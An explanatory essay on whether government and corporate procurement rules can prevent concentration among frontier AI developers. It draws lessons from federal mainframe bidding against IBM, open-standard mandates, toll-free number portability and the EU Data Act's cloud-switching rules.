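# Can large buyers' procurement rules prevent concentration among frontier AI developers?

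## What buying rules and market concentration mean here

Procurement is how an organisation buys goods and services from outside suppliers. A procurement rule is a binding condition on that process, set by a buyer for itself or by a legislature for many buyers. Most such rules aim to keep prices low and purchasing honest, but some also aim to make suppliers easier to replace. Governments have written rules of this second kind for computers since the 1960s, and the US government now writes them for artificial intelligence, where a handful of companies build the most capable systems. It is harder to say whether buying rules can also keep the number of those companies from falling, because the rules directly bind only the buyer.

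### Sellers and buyers

A frontier AI developer is a firm that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the best performance of the day. Training is the computing-intensive stage that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a policy brief from Georgetown University, named six well-funded companies behind the large US models: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list omits Elon Musk's xAI, which won a Pentagon contract for frontier AI two months later. Any count of frontier developers involves some judgement because "near the best" has no exact threshold.

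The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) regulates frontier developers based on how much computing they use. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computational operations, including later fine-tuning, and puts developers with annual revenue above $500 million in a separate class. A fixed threshold is easy to check, but it will probably become a poor marker of the frontier as computing gets cheaper. More firms will be able to cross it while still trailing the best models by a long way, so performance is the better test for counting real competitors.

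Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download. The General Services Administration (GSA) buys on behalf of other US agencies, and its contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026 defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters are public but whose training code and data are not, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Several competing hosts can run the same open-weight model, and the developer cannot take back the copies.

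The US federal government is the largest single purchaser of goods and services in the world, according to Eyre's *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement*, a Vanderbilt University policy paper that puts its 2021 spending on information technology alone at more than $92 billion. Its agencies sometimes buy together. In *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*, Robles (2026) described one such deal, in which agencies pay by the amount of text a model processes instead of the flat fee they paid before.

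Banks and other large firms buy models too, for their staff and to build into their own products. Cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, buy access to models and resell it. Eyre points to the ties between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic, which can make one cloud company a developer's reseller, computing supplier and investor at once. A purchasing rule would not work the same way at such a company as at a bank.

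### Why buyers get stuck

Suppose a bank pays one developer $10 million a year. A rival offers an equally good service for $8 million a year, but moving would cost $7 million in software changes, new testing and lost staff time. Over three years the bank would save only $6 million in fees, so it stays. The $7 million is its switching cost, which is the money, time and work a buyer must spend to change supplier. The bank is in lock-in, meaning that switching costs keep it with a supplier it would otherwise leave.

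In general, if switching costs S and the buyer looks T years ahead, the incumbent can charge up to S/T a year more than an equally good rival before the buyer leaves. For the bank, that limit is about $2.3 million a year. If a rule cuts the switching cost to $4 million, the bank will leave unless the incumbent lowers its price by roughly $0.7 million a year. If the incumbent does so, the bank gets a better deal and keeps the same supplier. A rule can therefore benefit the buyer as its drafters hoped without moving any contracts.

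Much of the switching cost in AI comes from work that a buyer has fitted to one model, such as prompts, software, staff habits and tests. Government buyers must also give each new system a security authorisation before using it. Cloud companies add to the switching cost by charging customers egress fees for taking their own data out.

In February 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and barred it from federal contracts, after the company refused to loosen its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's models had been the first on classified military networks. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September officials expected to finish moving the classified work within weeks. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026), an opinion piece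 from late October, said the military was still struggling to remove Anthropic's model, Claude, from mission-critical systems, though the press reports it links for this date from March. Even on the officials' account, a fast-tracked change of supplier took more than half a year. Vinh Nguyen, a former AI chief at the National Security Agency, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the United States is among the largest customers of a technology it "cannot easily walk away from".

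One defence is multi-homing, which means using several suppliers of the same service at once. In July 2025, the Pentagon brought in Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). But it was not multi-homing on classified networks, because Anthropic was for a time the only AI vendor approved for classified military use, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*.

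### Three kinds of rule, with a clause of each

A portability mandate is a rule that buyers must be able to move their data, software or workloads to another supplier at limited cost. For AI, the US example is section 4(d) of the Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office. It binds most federal agencies, though not the intelligence agencies, and it leaves out AI that forms part of a national security system. Agencies must put terms into their AI contracts to reduce the risk that changing vendors becomes "cost-prohibitive". The budget office offers examples of such terms:

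- the old vendor passes on its knowledge
- data and models are portable
- the agency has rights to code and models that the vendor produces under the contract
- licensing and pricing are transparent

An agency must address lock-in but can choose how. "Model portability" is limited because an agency can take its records, prompts and tests to another supplier, but not a closed model's parameters.

Modular contracting means buying a large system as separate smaller parts that different suppliers can win. Congress wrote it into law in 1996, and it is now in Title 41 of the U.S. Code. Agencies meet their need through "successive acquisitions of interoperable increments", where each increment follows common technical standards and can do its main job without later ones. An agency should award each contract within 180 days of requesting bids, and consider cancelling the increment if it cannot. Suppliers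 should deliver within 18 months of the request. These rules apply to major information technology systems, and only "to the maximum extent practicable", which gives agency heads considerable discretion.

Congress's stated reasons were that smaller purchases are easier to manage and that later parts can use newer technology. The link to lock-in comes from practitioners. 18F's *Why we love modular contracting* (2019), a post by a US government digital team, lists less vendor lock-in among the benefits the team sought in its work with the Forest Service and the State of California. An agency buying a chatbot this way would sign separate contracts for the document store, the user interface and the model, so that it could replace the model and keep the rest.

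A multi-vendor requirement is a rule that a buyer must keep two or more suppliers under contract for the same need. The closest thing in current AI policy is section 4(a) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), in which President Trump gave the military and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their procurement processes so that they can quickly bring in the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". Elsewhere in the memorandum he blamed earlier administrations for dangerous dependence on single vendors. But section 4(a) sets no minimum number of vendors, so an agency that could bring in four models and used only one would arguably comply. Eyre's proposal for cloud services is stricter and fits the definition. It would require agencies to contract with more than one cloud provider, partly to insure against outages and partly to keep any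 provider from benefiting from lock-in.

Buyers of physical parts have long used a second source, meaning another firm able to supply the same or a compatible product, often because the buyer insisted on having one. The concept only partly fits AI. Two hosts of the same open-weight model are full second sources for each other, but closed models from rival developers are only similar, so a buyer who switches between them has to test everything again.

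### Three meanings of concentration

People who say that AI is "concentrated" may mean any of three things, and mixing them up causes much confusion about procurement. Supplier concentration is how far one buyer's spending goes to a few suppliers. Market concentration is how far all sales in a market go to a few sellers. The third meaning concerns how many firms can train frontier models, regardless of what they sell.

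A rule can change supplier concentration without changing developers' shares of sales or the number of developers. For example, two agencies might each spend $100 million a year on AI, one entirely with developer A and the other entirely with developer B. If a multi-vendor requirement led each agency to split its spending evenly between the two, each agency's dependence on its main supplier would halve. The market would still have two developers, each selling $100 million a year.

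Real cases are less neat but can have the same result. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Pentagon added Grok, from Musk's company, and OpenAI's ChatGPT to an internal AI portal that already offered Google's Gemini. This gave the portal's users two more suppliers but added no new frontier developer, since all three firms were already training frontier models and were among the four companies with the July 2025 contracts. Market shares may have shifted a little, depending on how large the Pentagon's spending is compared with other buyers'.

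Economists and competition authorities usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squared percentage market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first firm's percentage share of sales, s₂ is the second firm's, and so on through all n firms. With four firms at 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Four equal firms would give 2,500, so the extra 500 points come from the firms' unequal size. Squaring gives larger shares more weight, so the leader, with 40 percent of sales, contributes over half of the index.

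The index runs from near 0, with many small sellers, to 10,000, with a single one. According to the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, US authorities regard a market between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. In a highly concentrated market they presume that a merger adding more than 100 points is likely to enhance market power. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, the shares would be 40, 30 and 30 and the index 3,400, an increase of 400. (The increase is always twice the product of the merging firms' shares, here 2 × 20 × 10.)

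The same formula can measure how concentrated a single buyer's spending is. When the two imaginary agencies split their purchases, each agency's index falls from 10,000 to 5,000, while the market's index stays at 5,000.

Concentration indicates a potential for anticompetitive harm, but the HHI has its own assumptions and limits (ProMarket, 2024). It depends on what counts as the market and who counts as a seller, and both limits are serious in AI. Four resellers with a quarter of sales each produce an HHI of 2,500 even if they all resell one developer's model, so the index can be middling when there is only one firm at the frontier. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines may pay no developer anything, so a widely used model can have a market share close to zero.

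### From a rule to the next model

For a purchasing rule to prevent concentration among developers, four things have to happen in order:

1. The rule changes a buyer's options. This fails if the rule is too loose to bind, or if no rival model is good enough for the job.
2. The buyer's purchases change. A buyer with new options may still prefer its old supplier, perhaps at a better price, like the bank above.
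3. Developers' revenue changes. The two agencies above changed their purchases completely, and neither developer's revenue moved by a dollar.
4. The new revenue changes who can afford to train the next model.

Training a frontier model is an endogenous sunk cost, meaning that firms cannot recover the money and that competing firms spend more as the market grows, because spending more improves quality. A larger market may therefore lead to models that cost more to train without increasing the number of firms. Developers also pay for training with money from investors, including the cloud companies, as well as revenue from customers. Eyre, who wants far more pro-competition rules in federal contracts, concedes that procurement policy alone cannot solve the problems of concentration in AI.

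Corrigan gives the main reasons for wanting procurement rules to prevent concentration: competition pushes firms to innovate, and a varied industry avoids a "digital monoculture" in which a few developers build nearly identical systems with the same weaknesses. But adding frontier developers also creates safety risks, because each one could mishandle a dangerous model and puts pressure on the others to hurry.

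## Competitive bidding for US government mainframes, 1965 to 1983

The best-measured attempt to use buying rules to loosen a dominant computer supplier's hold on the market began in 1965, when Congress put the General Services Administration (GSA) in charge of most large federal computer purchases. IBM led by a wide margin in mainframes, the large central machines on which organisations kept their accounts, payrolls and records. For about fourteen years, GSA gave little weight to what an office would spend on switching suppliers. Federal inventories listed each office's machines, so economists could later see what each office bought next and from whom.

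### GSA as overseer

The Brooks Act, named after Texas congressman Jack Brooks, gave the General Services Administration (GSA) authority over how federal agencies bought computers. It made the National Bureau of Standards responsible for technical standards and left fiscal policy to the president's budget office. GSA could pick the winning bid itself or leave the choice to the agency, which it usually did for small purchases.

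The agency first defined its needs and secured funding. It then settled technical requirements with the industry, including benchmarks, which were test programs that each bidder's machine had to run. The contract went to the vendor that met the stated needs at the lowest price. Losing bidders could protest, which sometimes reopened the process.

Programs written for one maker's mainframe generally did not run on another's, so an office that changed vendor had to convert its software, retrain its staff and run both machines side by side during the change. Officials called this switching cost the conversion cost. Cabral and Greenstein (1990), in *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems*, report that many participants believed GSA disregarded it, though GSA never put such a practice in writing. Brooks wanted to end "sole source" purchases, in which an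 agency dealt with only one vendor, usually the incumbent. GSA also had trouble checking agencies' estimates, because an office that liked its supplier could exaggerate the cost of leaving. Around 1979, GSA moved to systematic estimates, which it typically added to the bids of vendors with incompatible machines, but it took several more years to develop a practical method of estimating.

Some officials thought the pressure fell on IBM in particular. Paul Werling, in a 1983 dissertation on the act, reported it as common knowledge among federal computer staff that Brooks's committee would delay IBM orders where it could.

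### Which offices stayed with IBM

If that was so, IBM should have kept a smaller share of its federal customers than other vendors did. Greenstein (1990), in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages*, tested this on 2,282 federal mainframe purchases between 1972 and 1983, which he reconstructed by comparing successive inventories. He left out machines designed specially for the government, so the rest did much the same work as mainframes in private firms. IBM sold the most machines, 558, followed by Univac with 513, Honeywell with 342 and Burroughs with 254.

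The contrast with private industry is clearest in repeat purchases. Surveys by the market researchers International Data Corporation found that about 90 percent of private IBM users who bought again stayed with IBM, against 60 to 80 percent for other vendors' users. Among federal offices that owned only IBM systems, 175 of 310 purchases went to IBM, or 56 percent. Burroughs alone took 65 of the others. Honeywell kept 84 percent of its federal sites and Univac 73 percent. (The rates for Burroughs, DEC, NCR and Control Data were 60, 54, 47 and 46 percent, but each rests on 26 purchases or fewer.)

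IBM's share of the federal government's mainframes fell from 40 percent in 1971 (1,205 of 3,029 machines) to 28 percent in 1983 (661 of 2,395). Counting each machine under its original maker, the fleet's Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of supplier concentration, fell from about 2,360 to about 1,800. These figures give small and large machines equal weight, so part of the drop may come from agencies replacing many small IBM machines from the early 1960s with fewer, larger ones, some of them also made by IBM.

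To separate the possible causes, Greenstein fitted a multinomial logit, a statistical model of choice among several options. For each purchase, every vendor j has a score u_j, and the probability that the office picks that vendor is

Pr(j) = exp(u_j) / [exp(u_1) + exp(u_2) + … + exp(u_5)]

The five vendors are Burroughs, Control Data, Honeywell, IBM and Univac. A vendor's score depends on its history with the office, such as whether the office already had one of the vendor's systems, how much the office had invested and how old the office's newest machine was. It also depends on the kind of buyer and the kind of system the buyer wanted. One extra point multiplies a vendor's odds against any given rival by about 2.7. The main sample has 559 purchases, all by offices that previously had no system or had systems from only one vendor.

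A system on site from a vendor other than IBM added 2.90 points to that vendor's score, while an IBM system added only 1.12 to IBM's. The amount of money already invested made little difference for any vendor. So far, the estimates fit the belief that the rules worked against IBM.

Greenstein then distinguished offices by which IBM machine they had. Agencies bought many 1400-series machines in the early 1960s, but these could not run the same software as IBM's later System/360 and its successor, the 370. IBM offered an emulator, a program that made the new machine imitate the old one, but government auditors considered it a poor long-term solution. An office with a 1400 therefore had to redo its software whether it stayed with IBM or left, while an office with a 360 could move to a 370 and keep its programs.

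Once the model included this difference, a 360 or 370 on site gave IBM an advantage of 1.89 points, and an older IBM machine gave it none. Systems from other vendors gave their makers an advantage of 2.84 points. Greenstein concludes that IBM lost federal customers at least as much because its own product lines were incompatible with each other as because of biased procedures, and that both probably contributed. The remaining gap of about one point cuts IBM's odds by more than half, other things equal, but the estimates are imprecise (the standard error on the IBM term alone is 0.73).

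The study has limits, most of which Greenstein acknowledges. An office may return to a vendor because leaving is expensive or because it likes the vendor, and purchase records don't show which. The test also compares federal offices with one another, but private firms, which had also bought many 1400-series machines, stayed with IBM about 90 percent of the time. Perhaps federal offices kept their old machines longer, or perhaps the bidding rules had their effect specifically at offices with 1400s, where nobody could argue that staying with IBM would save the software. Greenstein treats the second explanation as one of two that fit his estimates. If it is right, the rules changed purchases, but only where lock-in was already weak.

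### The auditors' objection

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress, thought that neglecting conversion costs wasted money. GAO's February 1980 letter report, *Review of Selected Computer System Procurements*, pointed out that conversion could cost millions of dollars and that an agency could avoid it by staying with its vendor or buying compatible equipment. In June, GAO (1980) published details of six purchases in which the agency had changed vendors. The agencies had counted a total of about $6.0 million in conversion costs when they compared bids, but the conversions were going to cost $56.2 million.

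GAO redid the comparisons with fuller cost figures and found that two of the six contracts should have gone to the incumbent. A third would still have gone to the same newcomer. In the other three, the incumbent had declined to bid, had stopped making computers, or had been disqualified by the agency. So the auditors did not find that counting conversion costs would shut newcomers out. They put the avoidable spending at $5.1 million, a modest part of the total.

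At the Department of Energy's research centre in Richland, Washington, the contractor that ran the computers estimated the cost of rewriting the software from 18 benchmark programs out of about 1,000. Benchmark programs tend to be simple and well documented, unlike the others. The work cost $3.4 million instead of the estimated $366,000. GAO believed that the incumbent, Control Data, would have won against Univac if Energy had known the actual cost.

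At the direction of the House Appropriations Committee, the Veterans Administration tried to count conversion costs when it bought a new benefits system, but GSA would not let it. IBM, the incumbent, did not bid and gave the exclusion of conversion costs as one reason. Honeywell won, and the agency then spent nearly $8.5 million moving its existing programs to the new machines as a stopgap. Keeping the old computer until the new system was ready would have cost $5.9 million.

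GAO still supported competition, but it thought the purpose was to meet the government's minimum needs at the lowest total cost, which did not require equal odds for every bidder. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, had advised in 1979 that the Brooks Act left GSA free to decide when to count conversion costs. GAO urged GSA to issue its draft regulation, which listed the costs that agencies should count and barred them from adding others, such as redesigning software or writing documentation that should already have existed. Without that restriction, an agency could inflate its estimate to protect a favoured supplier.

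The report also contains two cases in which replacing a computer was cheap. The Federal Crop Insurance Corporation had rewritten its programs in a standard version of COBOL, a common business programming language, before it knew which computer it would get. The staff who had written the programs moved 312,600 lines of code to a Honeywell machine in two months for $47,430, or about 15 cents a line. The programs were simple and their writers did the conversion, but later open-standard mandates rest on the same idea. The Army Corps of Engineers replaced an IBM 360/50 with a larger, compatible IBM 370/155. Ten vendors submitted 11 proposals, and conversion cost about $33,000.

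The second case shows how much the definition of competition matters. The ten vendors competed on price, but the Corps still ended up with an IBM design, much as an agency might choose among several resellers of one developer's model. Other companies, of which Amdahl was the best known, built plug-compatible mainframes that ran IBM's software without changes. Amdahl's machines worked as second sources for IBM's hardware, but according to Werling, Brooks's committee refused to let GSA treat a purchase limited to IBM-compatible machines as fully competitive. By 1983 the federal fleet contained ten Amdahl systems.

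### When it pays to ignore the cost of switching

Cabral and Greenstein reply that the auditors assumed the bids would have been the same under a different rule. A vendor can bid higher if it knows the government will add conversion costs to its rival's price. In the Energy case, Univac's winning bid was 55 percent below its listed government price. The savings GAO calculated depend on Control Data not raising its own bid once a conversion allowance protected it.

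The model has two suppliers of identical computers, one with a production cost of c_h per machine and the other with a lower cost of c_l. Each office buys one machine and values it at u. A share m of the offices already uses the higher-cost supplier, and the rest use the lower-cost one. An office that changes supplier pays a switching cost s, which varies by office, and both suppliers know each office's s.

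Suppose first that the government ignores switching costs and takes the lowest price. The cheaper firm bids just under c_h and wins every office. All offices pay c_h, and those that were with the dearer firm also pay to convert. With E(s) as the average switching cost, the government's average gain per office is

u − c_h − m × E(s)

Now suppose that each office counts its switching cost in full. What happens depends on whether s is larger than the cost gap between the two firms, c_h − c_l:

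- If s is larger than the gap, the incumbent keeps the office. It can charge its rival's cost plus s, so the dearer firm charges c_l + s and the cheaper firm charges c_h + s.
- If s is smaller, the cheaper firm wins everywhere. It charges its own existing customers c_h + s. To the others it charges c_h − s, which comes to c_h once they have paid to convert.

Averaged over all offices, the government's gain is then

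u − c_h − (E(s) − m × K)

The term K is an average over two groups of offices. A share F has switching costs below the gap, with a mean of s_low, and every other office counts at the size of the gap itself:

K = F × s_low + (1 − F) × (c_h − c_l)

In the numerical example, the two firms' costs are 1.1 and 1, the machine is worth 2, switching costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half the offices are with the higher-cost firm. The rule that ignores switching costs gives a gain of 2 − 1.1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. Under the rule that counts them, a tenth of the offices have a switching cost below the cost gap of 0.1, and their average is 0.05, so K = 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.095. The gain is then 2 − 1.1 − (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.095) = 0.4475.

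In a simple example, two government offices each have a switching cost of 0.5. The first already buys from the cheaper firm. If the government counts switching costs, it pays 1.6 for a machine that cost 1 to make, and if it ignores them, it pays 1.1. The second office buys from the more expensive firm. It pays 1.5 if switching costs count. If they don't, it pays 1.1 for the machine and 0.5 for conversion, or 1.6 in total. Ignoring switching costs saves the government money overall but leaves the second office slightly worse off. Cabral and Greenstein therefore expect complaints about unnecessary switching even when the rule is right for the government as a whole.

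The result reverses if enough offices already use the more expensive firm, because then most of the government has to convert. In this example the two rules break even when m = 0.5 / 0.595, or about 84 percent. So whether GSA's practice made sense depended on whether the big incumbents, such as IBM and Univac, had lower costs than their challengers. Cabral and Greenstein note that this question never came up in the debate.

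The best rule in their example lies between the extremes. If the government counts a fraction p of each switching cost, its gain for any p of at least 0.1 works out to

0.95 − 0.5p − 0.0025/p²

which is highest at p = 0.215, where the gain is about 0.79. At that weight, offices with a switching cost above roughly 0.47 stay where they are, which avoids the most expensive conversions, while incumbents can add only about a fifth of the switching cost to their prices.

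The example also gives each firm's sales, which determine the HHI. Before the bidding, each firm has half the offices, so the HHI is 5,000.

| Weight on switching costs | Government's gain per office | Offices the cheaper firm supplies | HHI after bidding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 100% | 10,000 |
| 0.215 | 0.79 | 73% | about 6,080 |
| Full | 0.4475 | 55% | 5,050 |

In this example, a rule that makes suppliers easier to replace increases concentration because it lets the more efficient firm win the whole market. The rule that divides the market most evenly is the worst for the government. The pattern could change with different costs, but in this model tougher bidding need not come with a more even market.

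The model also assumes two vendors and a single round of bidding. In practice, a firm that sold nothing would presumably leave, and the survivor would have no rival to hold its price down in the next round. The model assumes that both firms always bid, whereas IBM stayed out of the Veterans Administration contest partly because of the rule. Cabral and Greenstein acknowledge in a note that the comparison would change if the government wanted its purchases to support smaller vendors, as people commonly alleged when agencies bought from IBM's competitors. The higher prices and conversion bills would then be the cost of keeping those firms in business.

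### IBM's share of the whole market

There is some evidence that federal orders supported IBM's rivals. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999), in *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry*, mention that Honeywell and Univac, whose machines were incompatible with IBM's, found willing buyers in the federal government, particularly the military. Nobody has shown that either would have left the business without those orders. General Electric and RCA did leave, several years after the Brooks Act passed, and sold their computer operations to Honeywell and Univac respectively. In 1986, Univac's parent company merged with Burroughs to form Unisys, which combined the two vendors that had taken the most business from IBM at its own federal sites.

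IBM's position in the market as a whole changed little. Some years before 1975, *Time* put IBM's share of US computer hardware at 68 percent and reported a consultants' forecast that it would fall to 60 percent by 1975. Around 1990, the *Mainframes Market Overview* still ranked IBM first among mainframe vendors, with 64 percent by one research firm's count, and Unisys a distant second. The two percentages measure different things, so the small gap between them means little, but they don't suggest that the market had opened up. Makers of compatible machines had not weakened IBM's position much either. According to *Big Blues*, a 1987 press article, IBM had about 85 percent of the market for large computers that ran its mainframe software, after losing a few points in a year, mainly to Amdahl.

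The Brooks Act did not apply to private firms, which limited its effect on IBM's share of the whole market. Suppose, for illustration, that federal offices bought one mainframe in ten and private firms bought the rest. If the rules cut IBM's share of federal orders from 68 percent to 24 percent, roughly its share of the federal purchases that Greenstein counted, its share of the whole market would fall by 4.4 points.

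### Client/server computing

IBM lost its dominance because large organisations switched from systems that ran nearly everything on one central mainframe to client/server computing. In client/server computing, personal computers on people's desks (the clients) handle data entry and display, while other machines on the network (the servers) hold the databases and process transactions.

Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, studied the move from mainframes to smaller computers using surveys that covered more than half of the large-scale computer users in the United States. Mainframes' share of all US computer spending fell sharply from 1970 to the mid-1980s as smaller machines spread, but they remained the main equipment in large organisations' central data centres until about 1990. Smaller computers could not do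 that work until 1989, when networks let many of them do it together. Sales, profits and market value then fell steeply at firms that sold traditional large systems, and IBM lost the leading position it had held for decades.

In October 1989, the Los Angeles Times' *3 Computer Makers Unveil Mainframes* still described the $45 billion-a-year mainframe market as dominated by IBM, but reported that growing numbers of users were leaving for mid-size and desktop machines. These machines had become good products in other markets, serving individual workers and smaller tasks, before they could compete for a corporation's central systems. The federal bids, by contrast, had mostly moved orders between existing mainframe makers.

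The change still took years. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1994), in *The Competitive Crash in Large-Scale Commercial Computing*, observe that many buyers in the early 1990s chose to wait until the new technology matured. Mainframe capacity in corporate data centres was still growing, but more slowly. In the later study, Bresnahan and Greenstein tested several explanations for the delay and rejected vendor lock-in. The evidence pointed to what they call co-invention, the work users must do to fit a new technology to their organisation, which costs most where applications are complex and unusual. Bidding rules can make a vendor's price easier to beat, and common standards can make programs easier to move, but an organisation that wants to work differently must do most of the redesign itself.

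## Portability mandates, from open standards to cloud switching

The Federal Crop Insurance Corporation could move its programs to another maker's mainframe for 15 cents per line of code because it had already rewritten them in a standard language. From the late 1980s, the US government tried to make such moves routine by writing technical standards into its purchasing rules. Regulators later applied the same idea to telephone numbers and cloud computing. The results depended on what each rule made portable and how much of the switching cost it eliminated.

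### What a mandate has to cover

A bank that wants to move its loan-processing software from one cloud company to another must first export its records in a format the new supplier can read. A rule can require export in an open format, but the export may leave out access settings, logs and other data that have built up around the records. The software also relies on the old supplier's services through interfaces, the fixed commands by which one program uses another. A rule can require suppliers to support the same interfaces, so that the bank has little to rewrite. But suppliers can often comply by supporting only a small common core and keeping their most useful features outside it. Customers use those features, and their software stops being portable.

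The bank may also need help from the old supplier's engineers, and a supplier can meet a vague duty to help while still answering slowly. The bank may have to pay to take its data out, and capping that fee doesn't reduce the cost of running both systems during the move. A deadline keeps the old supplier from stalling, but if it is too short, the bank can lose its rights halfway through the move.

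### POSIX and GOSIP

POSIX is a standard for how programs ask an operating system to do things such as open a file or start another program. Engineers based it on Unix, an operating system that many computer makers sold in slightly different versions. The National Bureau of Standards, which the Brooks Act had put in charge of federal computer standards, adopted POSIX in 1988 as Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 151. Agencies that needed this kind of operating system then had to specify POSIX when buying one. The bureau, soon renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set up a programme to test products.

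A program that followed POSIX strictly could run on any compliant system once someone had recompiled it, or translated its source code again for the new machine. Most Unix vendors complied, so agencies had several suppliers to choose from. But the federal standard did not cover windows and menus, databases or networking. Microsoft then had Windows NT certified by adding a component that ran POSIX programs, though those programs could not open a window or use the network. An agency could therefore buy NT under the federal standard and write its software for Windows' own interfaces, which tied it to Microsoft.

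No study like Greenstein's of mainframes exists for POSIX, so the standard's effect on vendors' market shares is uncertain. Windows, and later the free operating system Linux, took much of the server business that Sun, Hewlett-Packard and IBM had built on Unix. Linux follows POSIX closely, which made Unix programs easier to move to it. POSIX probably helped buyers leave the established Unix vendors, but only after a good substitute had appeared, and federal purchasing did not produce that substitute.

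GOSIP, the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile, was a more ambitious mandate and failed outright. At the time, each large computer maker had its own network design, and machines from different makers often could not exchange data. From August 1990, agencies buying new networks had to ask for products that followed OSI, a family of international networking standards. But OSI products were few and expensive. The rival TCP/IP protocols, which the Defense Department had funded and which now run the Internet, already worked and came with most Unix systems. Agencies had to buy OSI capability but did not have to use it, and they could buy TCP/IP alongside it. In 1995 NIST revised the standard to let agencies choose Internet protocols instead, which ended the mandate in practice.

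Digital Equipment, the vendor most visibly committed to OSI, had rebuilt its own network design around it and gained little. Cisco's routers, the machines that pass data between networks, handled many protocols, and the company became by far the largest router maker in the 1990s. The Internet protocols were fully open, but the market for the equipment that ran them was still highly concentrated.

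### An open format for office documents

In July 2014 the UK government told its departments to use OpenDocument Format for documents that people edit together, and PDF or HTML for documents they only read. Any software company can support OpenDocument without paying for a licence. Microsoft had argued for including its own format, but its Office programs could already open and save OpenDocument files, so a department could comply without changing supplier.

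Twelve years later, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) still described Microsoft as the key provider of business software in *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). Microsoft's products remain central to the systems of most UK businesses and the public sector. The mandate covered files, but departments also depended on templates, staff habits and the links between Office and Microsoft's email, login and security products.

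### Toll-free numbers

The cleanest evidence on what portability does in a business market comes from toll-free 800 numbers in the United States. A company with an 800 number pays for incoming calls. Until 1993, the three digits after 800 identified the company's long-distance carrier, so a company that left AT&T for a rival such as MCI had to change its number, which it had usually printed on its catalogues, advertisements and business cards. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, required local telephone companies to install a new switching system, and from 1 May 1993 companies could keep their 800 numbers when they changed carrier.

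Economists could not be sure in advance that prices would fall. When switching is easier, a carrier has to charge its existing customers less to keep them. But it also has less reason to offer low prices to win new customers, because it can't count on keeping them, and it needs a smaller discount to attract a rival's customers. In a fast-growing market like this one, these last two effects could have outweighed the first.

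Viard (2007), in *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, measured the outcome using 219 contracts that AT&T issued to large business customers between February 1990 and October 1994. Each contract bundled several calling services. About a tenth included no toll-free service, and these served as a control group because the other services had always been portable. FCC rules kept AT&T from charging new and existing customers different prices for the same service, so a single price reflected both kinds of customer. The analysis adjusted for the cost of carrying the calls, the contract's size and length, and other factors.

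Prices on contracts with toll-free service fell by 7.8 percent. A fall of 3.4 points came after the FCC's decision in August 1991 but before portability began, presumably because customers already expected to be able to switch more easily when their contracts ended. The other 4.4 points came after portability began. Prices on the control contracts did not change significantly. Toll-free calls made up 31 percent of the average contract, so a 4.4 percent fall on the whole contract implies a fall of about 14 percent (4.4 / 0.31) on the toll-free part. Prices for services sold separately, which Viard tracked from 1988 to 1999, fell by a similar proportion at both AT&T and MCI. Prices fell more on larger contracts, which suggests that the biggest customers had been the most locked in.

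The evidence on market shares is much weaker. AT&T's share of toll-free revenue fell from 80 percent in early 1990 to 67 percent in late 1994, but much of that period came before portability, and Viard doesn't attribute the fall to it. Data on large mail-order firms suggest how rivals grew while toll-free numbers were still tied to carriers. Between 1989 and 1993, ten of these firms switched carrier, all away from AT&T, while the number using its rivals rose from 8 to 36. Most of the rivals' gains therefore came from firms new to the sample.

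When portability arrived, AT&T claimed to have won 10,000 customers worth $140 million, and MCI claimed 6,550 worth $170 million. Both carriers had an interest in inflating these figures, but if the figures are even roughly right, much of the switching cancelled out. Customers who stayed with their carrier also got lower prices, as did the bank that stayed with its AI developer.

In 2003, US mobile customers gained the right to keep their numbers when switching carriers. Chen, Shah and Zhu (2025), in *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition*, found that average prices then fell significantly and customers shifted between carriers, changing market shares. The larger carriers also cut their prices more aggressively, which would have helped them keep customers.

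Toll-free service was well suited to a portability rule because calls were nearly the same whichever carrier handled them, and losing the number was a large part of what made switching hard. One rule could remove that obstacle completely for every customer on the same day.

### The EU Data Act

The European Union's Data Act covers every part of cloud switching in one law. Its switching rules, which have applied since 12 September 2025, bind suppliers, so a small company gets the same rights as a ministry without having to negotiate them, which no single buyer's purchasing rule could achieve.

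A customer has to give at most two months' notice before switching. The transition then normally takes up to 30 days, during which the old provider must help with the move and keep the service running. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, the provider can take up to seven months, and the customer can also ask for more time. Customers must be able to export their data. Providers of raw computing and storage must also take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results from the new service. Providers of more specialised services, such as managed databases, do not have that duty, although their services are the hardest to replace. They only have to offer open interfaces and usable exports.

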